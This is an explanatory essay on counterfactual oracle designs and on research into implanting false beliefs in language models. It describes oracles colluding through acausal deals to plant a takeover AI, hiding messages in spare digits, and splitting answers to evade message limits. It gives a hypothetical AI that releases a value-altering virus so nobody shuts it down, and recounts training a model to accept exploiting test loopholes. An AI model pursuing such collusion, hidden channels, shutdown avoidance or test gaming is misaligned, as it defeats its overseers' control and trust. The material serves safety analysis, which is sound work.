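|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 30 | 0 | 15 |
| B | 50% | 0 | 20 | 10 |
| C | 10% | −1 | 19 | 17 |
| D | 10% | 31 | 1 | 4 |

Sane betting requires the agent to prefer A to B and C to D. Weak indifference requires it to prefer B to C, because B is better by 1 in both cases, and D to A for the same reason. These preferences form a cycle, so the agent has no best choice.

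One commenter questioned whether sane betting is always desirable, giving the example of an AI meant to raise human intelligence with nanomedicine. The AI can run careful studies with people's cooperation, or release a virus that raises intelligence faster and rewrites human values so that nobody will ever want to shut the AI down. Both options can have almost no risk of a shutdown, so sane betting requires the AI to pick the one with higher utility, which is the virus. The objection shows that sane betting does not make an agent safe, but it does not weaken the proof that the two conditions conflict.

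Armstrong's oracle avoids the contradiction by giving up the ability to bet sensibly on the draw. This is acceptable if the system only answers questions, but a poor choice if it manages money.

### Asking a second oracle

Armstrong and O'Rourke warn against asking a second oracle when an erasure hides an answer that people badly want, though this is the natural response. Let E1 and E2 be the erasures of the first and second oracles' answers. The first oracle is rewarded after E1, so it reports E(F | E1). If people then read the second oracle's answer, an oracle still influences F. The designers wanted E(F | E1, E2), the expected value of F when nobody reads either answer.

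The company with an unread profit of 6 shows the size of the error. Suppose each draw erases 1% of answers, and people ask a second oracle after an erasure but never a third. The second oracle answers 6. People read this 99% of the time, and the profit becomes 7.8. The first oracle foresees this and answers:

E(F | E1) = 0.99 × 7.8 + 0.01 × 6 = 7.782

If people were prepared to ask a third oracle, the first would predict roughly 8.9, the result of publishing a forecast of about 7.8. As more replacements are added, the first oracle's answer approaches 10.5, the prediction that comes true when published. Always asking again until an answer is not erased would therefore restore the self-confirming predictions that the erasures were meant to prevent. In the bank example, the answer could again be any of several forecasts that readers would make true.

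The second oracle need not belong to the same people. Suppose two investment firms independently build counterfactual oracles and ask both about this company. Each firm erases its own answers at random, but the other firm's forecast still reaches the market. If the oracles are alike and the profit responds to whichever forecast is public, each will answer *o* such that:

*o* = 0.99 × (4.2 + 0.6*o*) + 0.01 × 6

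This gives about 10.4, even though each firm followed the design correctly. If the firms used the same draw, both answers would be erased together and each oracle would forecast 6. A single owner with two oracles could instead reward each one only when both answers are erased, but with independent 1% draws this happens once in 10,000 questions. The wiki entry *Oracle AI* also lists a 2023 post in which Chris Leong asks about the risk of questioning a counterfactual oracle after an erasure has already hidden the answer.

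Using several oracles can also be dangerous in the other design, where people read every answer but the oracle must choose from a short list. Suppose the designers trust any message of up to five bits, which allows 32 different answers, but their question has 1,024 possible answers. They might ask one oracle for the first five bits and another for the rest. Each half would be safe alone, but the full ten bits might not be. If neither oracle can receive its reward until both have answered, each can supply half of a message that gets them released. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore recommend questions that people can divide into parts and check one at a time, so that each oracle can be rewarded and shut down before the next one starts.

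### Oracles that cooperate without communicating

Two oracles might coordinate without exchanging messages. LessWrong's *Acausal trade* describes how two agents can each benefit by predicting what the other wants and doing it, though neither can communicate with or affect the other. The idea comes from the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player does better by betraying the other, but both do worse if both betray than if both cooperate. A player who is sure that the other reasons exactly the same way may cooperate, expecting the other to do the same.

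A reader raised this worry in 2015 in the comments on *An Oracle standard trick*, Armstrong's proposal to use erasures by default. The reader asked whether an oracle, after repeated use, might conclude that there is an identical oracle whose message people are reading, and try to cooperate with it. Armstrong replied that barriers he had designed against acausal trade could prevent this.

In November 2019 he withdrew that assurance. *Hyperrationality and acausal trade break oracles* explains how two counterfactual oracles could make a deal. Each writes into its answer the design of a powerful AI that would give the other oracle the highest possible reward. An oracle gains nothing in the worlds where people read its answer, so it loses nothing by letting an AI take over those worlds. In return, when the draw erases its own answer, people have probably read the other oracle's answer and built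 the AI that maximises its reward.

Armstrong's earlier barriers do not work here because the deal is not purely acausal. The new AI can probably find out what each oracle wrote and reward only those that kept their side of the deal.

The deal looks attractive because the draws are rare. With independent 1% draws, when one oracle's answer is erased, people read the other's 99 times out of 100. Suppose these are the first oracle's rewards in those cases:

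| | Second oracle answers honestly | Second oracle writes the AI's design |
|---|---|---|
| First oracle answers honestly | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| First oracle writes the AI's design | 0.8 | 1 |

The AI can produce these results in the right-hand column without opening the oracle's box. It only has to control the quantity the oracle forecast, making the manipulative answer accurate and the honest one inaccurate. Both oracles earn more from the deal than from honesty, but each should be honest if it expects the other to be.

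Using only one oracle, or one draw for all of them, removes the opportunity but may leave the incentive. An oracle that is unsure whether others exist could design an AI that searches for them and rewards those that would have done the same. One commenter thought the problem could appear early, since an oracle that knows little is less able to rule out others. Asked about tomorrow's weather, it might write a message that persuades people to reward every oracle that writes such a message. Armstrong thought the probability was not too high at first, because the AI has to exist before the scoring and the other oracle's answer has to be erased.

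He added that the risk depends on how many digits the answer contains. An oracle could hide its message in the least significant digits, where it would reduce accuracy only slightly. But ten spare digits hold only about 33 bits, far too few for the design of an AI. The danger is much greater with long texts, or with many numerical answers that people could combine.

Another commenter described a version without any deliberate trade. One oracle predicts share prices and another predicts crop yields, each by simulating a world in which it does not exist. In the share-price oracle's simulation, the crop oracle's figures contain the code of a hostile AI, which takes over and manipulates the market so that the prices reproduce that code. The share-price oracle accurately reports those prices. The same happens with crop yields in the crop oracle's simulation, so each oracle's output leads to the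 other's.

The commenter suggested that each oracle should find every process in its simulation that has the same logical structure as the oracle, and replace that process's output with a blank. This would be like editing a simulated world so that every calculation of the millionth digit of pi gave 7. Another commenter objected that whoever poses the question would need a model of the other oracle. The reply was that the oracle could search for such processes itself. Nobody gave an exact test for what counts as the same computation.

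### A barrier against deals

In December 2019 Armstrong proposed a decision procedure meant to make an oracle refuse every such deal. He first explained why an oracle that considers only what its own choice causes would not be enough. Such an oracle will not start a deal, but another oracle can force one on it. If the second oracle visibly commits to writing the AI's design, the first faces the right-hand column of the table, where joining in earns 1 and honesty earns 0.5.

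Armstrong's procedure has two steps:

1. The oracle assumes that it will give some default answer, such as a blank, and that every copy or prediction of it will do the same. It works out what everyone else would do in response.
2. It holds those responses fixed and chooses the answer that is best for it.

If the first oracle is going to leave its answer blank, the second has nobody to trade with and answers honestly. With an honest partner, the first oracle earns 0.9 for honesty and 0.8 for manipulation, so it answers honestly too.

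The second oracle can try to defeat this by pretending that it will write the AI's design whatever happens. The first oracle then has to recognise that the threat is a bluff, because the second oracle would gain nothing by carrying it out if the first gave a blank answer. It also has to notice if some earlier agent built the second oracle so that it can't do anything else. The barrier therefore depends on the first oracle being good at detecting extortion.

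The procedure also makes the oracle act as if others respond to a blank, an assumption that its model does not support, because they respond to its real answer or to a prediction of it. Armstrong warned that this is a bad way to make decisions in general. The oracle would betray an exact copy of itself in the Prisoner's Dilemma, even though both would do better by cooperating. It would also design any successor to reason differently, so its designers would have to ensure that neither training nor self-improvement removed the barrier.

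*A note on misunderstanding the boundaries of models* treats the episode as an example of a result that remains valid within its model. The original safety results for oracles still hold under their assumptions, but they fail once acausal trade is included.

The barrier has a similar limit, because it works only if the oracle knows which oracle it is. If it might be any of several copies, it has a reason to choose the policy that is best for all of them, and the deal becomes attractive again. Armstrong's solution was to tell the oracle which box it is in, what time it is and which question it is answering, and to have it act as if this were true even when it is not.

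A commenter objected that a distant superintelligence could be simulating the oracle, including its training data and the question put to it. One suggested answer was to make the oracle assign a prior of zero to all such simulations. The oracle would then have a planted belief that no evidence could correct, and Armstrong's method was supposed to make such beliefs unnecessary. The commenter added that the designers would have to build in this prior before the oracle existed, because any instruction they put in the question could appear in the simulation too.

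## Implanted belief and pretence in language models

A large language model is a neural network that developers have trained to continue text. Any knowledge or preferences it has are spread across the same billions of numbers, called weights, whereas an expected-utility maximiser keeps its probabilities and utilities separate. The language model also has no explicit utility function, so nobody can scale its utility in the worlds where its answer goes unread.

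A language model can be made to act on a falsehood in several ways. A user can tell it to assume that cakes bake at 450°F, or give it a character to play, such as a medieval physician. A developer can also train it until it asserts the falsehood unprompted. The first two resemble what a lawyer does when she accepts in court that her client is innocent, whether or not she believes it. Training might instead produce a false belief, and since 2025 researchers have been building tests to find out whether it does.

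### Training on documents from an invented world

*Modifying LLM Beliefs with Synthetic Document Finetuning* (Wang, Griffin and colleagues, 2025) describes the method that most of these experiments use. The researchers choose a false claim and have a language model write thousands of documents that take it for granted, such as news articles and textbook passages. They then train the target model on these documents as if they were more of the web text it originally learned from. In one example, they taught Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku false facts about baking. They reported that the method worked for all but the most implausible claims. But they counted a model as believing a claim if it consistently behaved as if the claim were true, and a model that pretended well enough would also meet that standard.

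Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, designed harder tests. They implanted 24 false facts, one at a time, in Llama 3.3 70B, a model from Meta with 70 billion weights. The facts were of four kinds:

- events after the model's training data ends, such as Indonesia withdrawing its application to join the BRICS group in January 2025
- invented events from before that date, such as the golfer Dustin Johnson rejecting a move to the LIV league in 2022
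- subtle technical errors, such as Roman concrete repairing itself by absorbing methane
- egregious errors, such as gravity weakening with the cube of distance instead of the square

Implanting each fact took 40,000 documents of about 500 tokens (words or pieces of words), mixed with as many ordinary web pages. For comparison, Slocum and colleagues put each fact in a system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before a conversation. They had another model write 20 prompts, each as convincing as possible, and kept the best. They also tried editing the weights thought to store a fact, but this did poorly on nearly every test.

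The less plausible a fact was to the original model, the harder it was to implant. The probability that the model initially assigned to the false answer accounted for about 60% of the variation in success on most tests.

### Using the fact in other reasoning

A model that believed cakes bake at 450°F should use that temperature even when it isn't asked about it. Slocum and colleagues asked models for the code for a smart oven, for safety rules in commercial bakeries, and for an estimate of a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on how fast hot ovens wear out. Another model judged whether each answer fitted the false fact or the true one. The models trained on documents usually reasoned from the false fact, but so did the models that had only received it in a prompt.

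This test cannot distinguish belief from assumption, because the lawyer also works out what would follow if her client were innocent. But it can detect when a model is only reciting a claim. When Slocum and colleagues replaced the varied documents with 40,000 paraphrases of one description, the model still gave the false answer to direct questions, but was much worse at using it in other reasoning.

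In an ideal reasoner, the laws of probability determine how a false belief affects other beliefs, but trained models are less consistent. *What happens when you train models on false facts* compared a model with 3 billion weights and one with 8 billion. In the smaller model, related beliefs moved in the expected direction, but unrelated beliefs that should not have changed also moved. Unrelated beliefs changed less in the larger model, but related ones did not always adjust.

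### Holding up under challenge

The methods differed more clearly when the models were challenged. Slocum and colleagues told each model that somebody had just trained it on something false, and asked it to answer according to what it actually believed. In another test, the model had to find the errors in a passage that stated the implanted fact. In a third, another model argued against the fact for four turns. The prompted models often abandoned the fact, while the models trained on documents mostly kept it unless it was egregiously false. Some of the trained models defended it with details from the invented world.

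Slocum and colleagues also told an ordinary model to pretend that a fact was true. It answered plain questions as if the fact were true, but was poor at keeping this up once they told it to scrutinise its reasoning. The document-trained models did not abandon their implanted facts in this way, which is evidence that they were doing something other than pretending on request.

Extra reasoning did little to change a model's position on implanted facts. Slocum and colleagues implanted six facts in Qwen3-32B, a model that writes out its reasoning before it answers, and let it reason for up to about 1,200 tokens. It changed its position partway through at most 10% of the time. It may have held the facts firmly, or, as Slocum and colleagues suggest, current training may give models no reason to question their earlier conclusions.

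Some results fit neither belief nor pretence. One model used the inverse-cube law to solve physics problems, but correctly marked it as false when it had to criticise a passage containing it. *How can you tell if you've instilled a false belief in your LLM?*, which replicated some of Wang and colleagues' results, argues that language models lack crisp beliefs and have something more like a collection of "belief-like behavioral tendencies". If so, the question of whether a model believes a fact may have no single answer, even when every test is sound.

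### Training a model to pretend

Slocum and colleagues also put a notice at the top of each training document, stating that it was synthetic and meant to make language models believe something false. The models could recognise the warning when asked about it, yet training on the documents still implanted every kind of fact except the egregious ones, about as well as it had without the notice.

Then they trained a model on conversations instead of documents. Each conversation began with a system prompt that listed the false facts, labelled them as false, and instructed the model to pretend to the user that they were true. The model practised asserting the facts only as part of this pretence, and after training it no longer asserted them without the prompt.

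Slocum and colleagues suggest that training changed the part of the model that handles role-play and left its ordinary truth-telling alone, but they did not test this directly. The format also mattered. Placing an instruction to pretend above documents made the implanting of facts less effective but did not always prevent it.

This is the most encouraging of the results for a designer who wants an as-if belief, because it shows that training can change what a model does in one setting without changing what it asserts in others. But like the lawyer, the pretending model reasons from a false premise, whereas Armstrong's oracle does not.

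### Reading the model's internal activity

Researchers train a truth probe, a simple classifier, on a network's internal activity as it processes statements they know to be true or false, then apply it to new statements. Slocum and colleagues found that for most facts the probe classed the implanted falsehood as true and the real fact as false. This happened with prompted models as well as document-trained ones, so a model can pass this test and still abandon the falsehood in a debate.

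The researchers made the test harder by training a probe to catch implanted falsehoods. They implanted 20 false facts and 20 true ones in a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, and added 20 facts to the test that they had not implanted. Each time, they trained the probe on 59 of the 60 facts and tested it on the one left out. It caught most of the falsehoods, but missed all of those about events after the training data ended and three of the five about invented events from before.

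Even if a probe can pick out an implanted fact, the model may still believe it. Slocum and colleagues found that the probe relied partly on features linked to hypothetical scenarios, which would fit pretence. But it also relied on how normal a text seemed, and the synthetic training documents contained more words expressing surprise than ordinary web pages do, so the probe may have detected their style.

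### Playing Darwin

Role-play is a useful comparison because nobody supposes that a model asked to speak as Charles Darwin has forgotten modern biology. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) had Llama 3.3 70B play 15 historical characters. They collected false statements that each character would have believed, such as Darwin's belief that light travels through an invisible aether. They had the model assert such a statement, told it that many experts disagreed, and recorded whether it stood by the claim. They also checked whether it used the claim in later reasoning, and measured how far training moved the claim's score on a truth probe, where 0 is the average for false statements and 1 the average for true ones.

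| Training | Stood by the falsehood | Reasoned from it | Movement on the probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 question-and-answer examples in character | 14% | 35% | 0.05 |
| Deeper character training | 62% | 70% | 0.12 |
| Training that causes emergent misalignment | 56% | 82% | 0.28 |

The deeper training started from a written account of the character's outlook and had the model practise describing itself in character. In emergent misalignment, a model trained on one narrow kind of bad behaviour, here bad medical advice, becomes harmful in many unrelated ways as a side effect. The emergent misalignment row covers different falsehoods from the other rows, and its probe figure is for claims that deny or endorse historical atrocities, so the comparison is rough.

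The model trained on 300 examples behaved like an actor. When challenged, it stood by statements 65% of the time if they were true both in the character's day and now, but it withdrew most of the character's errors, often while still speaking in character. The other two kinds of training look more like a change of belief. On Llama, the deeper character training also made the model more likely to deny modern truths that its character would have rejected.

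These findings depend partly on the probes, and *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) gives reasons to distrust such probes. The researchers collected 8,916 answers from three models, some given as an ordinary assistant and some as characters such as a flat-earther or a Ptolemaic astronomer. When they placed true and false answers under the same character's prompt, several existing probes did worse than chance at telling them apart.

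One cause was that the probes failed to distinguish true answers from answers that followed instructions. Von Klinski and colleagues asked for 7 + 6 in square brackets, then gave the model's probes a correct answer in round brackets and a wrong one in square brackets. A probe that always ranked the correct answer as truer would score 1, and chance is 0.5. On Llama 3.3 70B, all but one of the existing probes scored between 0.03 and 0.39, so they usually ranked the wrong answer that followed the instruction higher. The remaining probe's scale was reversed throughout. A probe of this kind could rate an implanted fact as true merely because the model is producing what its training or prompt calls for.

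Von Klinski and colleagues trained a new probe on examples in which the model was told to answer wrongly, so obeying meant giving a false answer. The probe scored about 0.98 on Llama's role-play answers, even when true and false answers shared a prompt. But avoiding the known confusions may not be enough, because on another model, Gemma 4, an older probe passed all three of their tests for such confusions almost perfectly and still scored only 0.17 on answers that shared a character's prompt.

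### A belief that a prompt switches on

Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, tried to combine the convenience of a prompt with the depth of document training. They trained Qwen3-8B on synthetic documents about thousands of facts, each document preceded by its fact in a marked section of the prompt. They then put a fact the model had never seen in that section and counted how often the model acted on it without mentioning where it came from. On simple questions, the original model did so 9% of the time. The rate was 65% after training on 100 facts and 86% after 10,000.

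The original model often went along with a fact in its prompt, but it usually added something like "the provided facts state", as a person might when talking about an assumption. A model that stops adding the phrase may have come to believe the fact, or it may still be assuming the fact and have learned not to say so. Sutradhar and Roger also used a reward to discourage the phrase directly, and acknowledged that this made their measure harder to trust because they had trained the model to do well on it.

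Other evidence was mixed. When a user pushed back, the model gave up its implanted facts more often than models each trained on documents about a single fact. But Sutradhar and Roger found no sign of hidden disbelief in its internal activity. They used a tool that translates activity in a network's middle layers into words, and counted words such as "false" and "mistaken". These words came up often when the original model processed a false fact in its prompt. In the trained model, they came up about as rarely for implanted facts as for true ones. The trained model also remained better than the single-fact models at telling real things from invented ones.

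If this is belief, it is an odd kind, because it lasts only while the fact is in the prompt. Bratman's builder likewise assumes top prices only while planning his project, but he would admit that he was assuming them.

### Whether an implanted idea guides later learning

A belief should also affect what someone learns from new experience. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) implanted in Llama 3.3 70B the idea that exploiting loopholes in programming tests is acceptable. The model expressed the idea, applied it to related questions and defended it in debate. The researchers then trained it on tasks with loopholes. Models that learn to exploit loopholes can become harmful in other ways too. A short instruction during training that presented the exploits as acceptable largely prevented this, but the implanted idea did not, and models with the idea ended up worse than those without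 it.

The method did shape later learning when the documents connected two things that the model had not previously associated. Jose and Stastny conclude that the method struggles to override an association the model already has. Their result means that a model can pass the tests of belief depth and still learn from new training in ways its designers did not expect. It does not prove that the model was pretending, since a stronger association can also override a real belief. The result matters in practice because Anthropic trains Claude partly on synthetic documents written to agree with its statement of Claude's intended values.

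### Rewarding a language model only for unread answers

Nobody appears to have published an experiment that trains a language model as a counterfactual oracle or rewards one only for answers that people never read, though companies may have tried it privately. Armstrong and O'Rorke trained a small network on 26 invented companies, but it was not a language model. The closest thing to a training procedure is the alternation between read mode and reward mode that Everitt, Ortega and colleagues described. Holtman gave a mathematical design but did not train a language model on it.

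Developers commonly train chat models in nearly the opposite way to the erasure design. People, or other models in their place, read and rate the answers, so the reward depends on how a reader reacts. The erasure design would be easiest to try in forecasting, where a program can compare a hidden answer with the eventual outcome. Developers would adjust the model's weights only when an answer had been erased.

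If such a model learned to forecast as if nobody would read its answers, it might believe that nobody reads them, or it might know about its readers and disregard them when forecasting. The tests of belief depth suggest a way to check which. Outside the forecasting task, the developers could ask the model to book staff to read its forecasts. If it believed that nobody reads them, it would probably book none.

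Booking enough staff would still not show that the model worked as Armstrong intended. His oracle takes its readers into account, but its reward does not depend on what happens when they read its answer. A network trained only on erased answers is never trained on a case where a published forecast changes its own outcome, so it might never learn to take readers into account. Its answers could look the same as those of Armstrong's oracle until later training made its reward depend on how readers respond.
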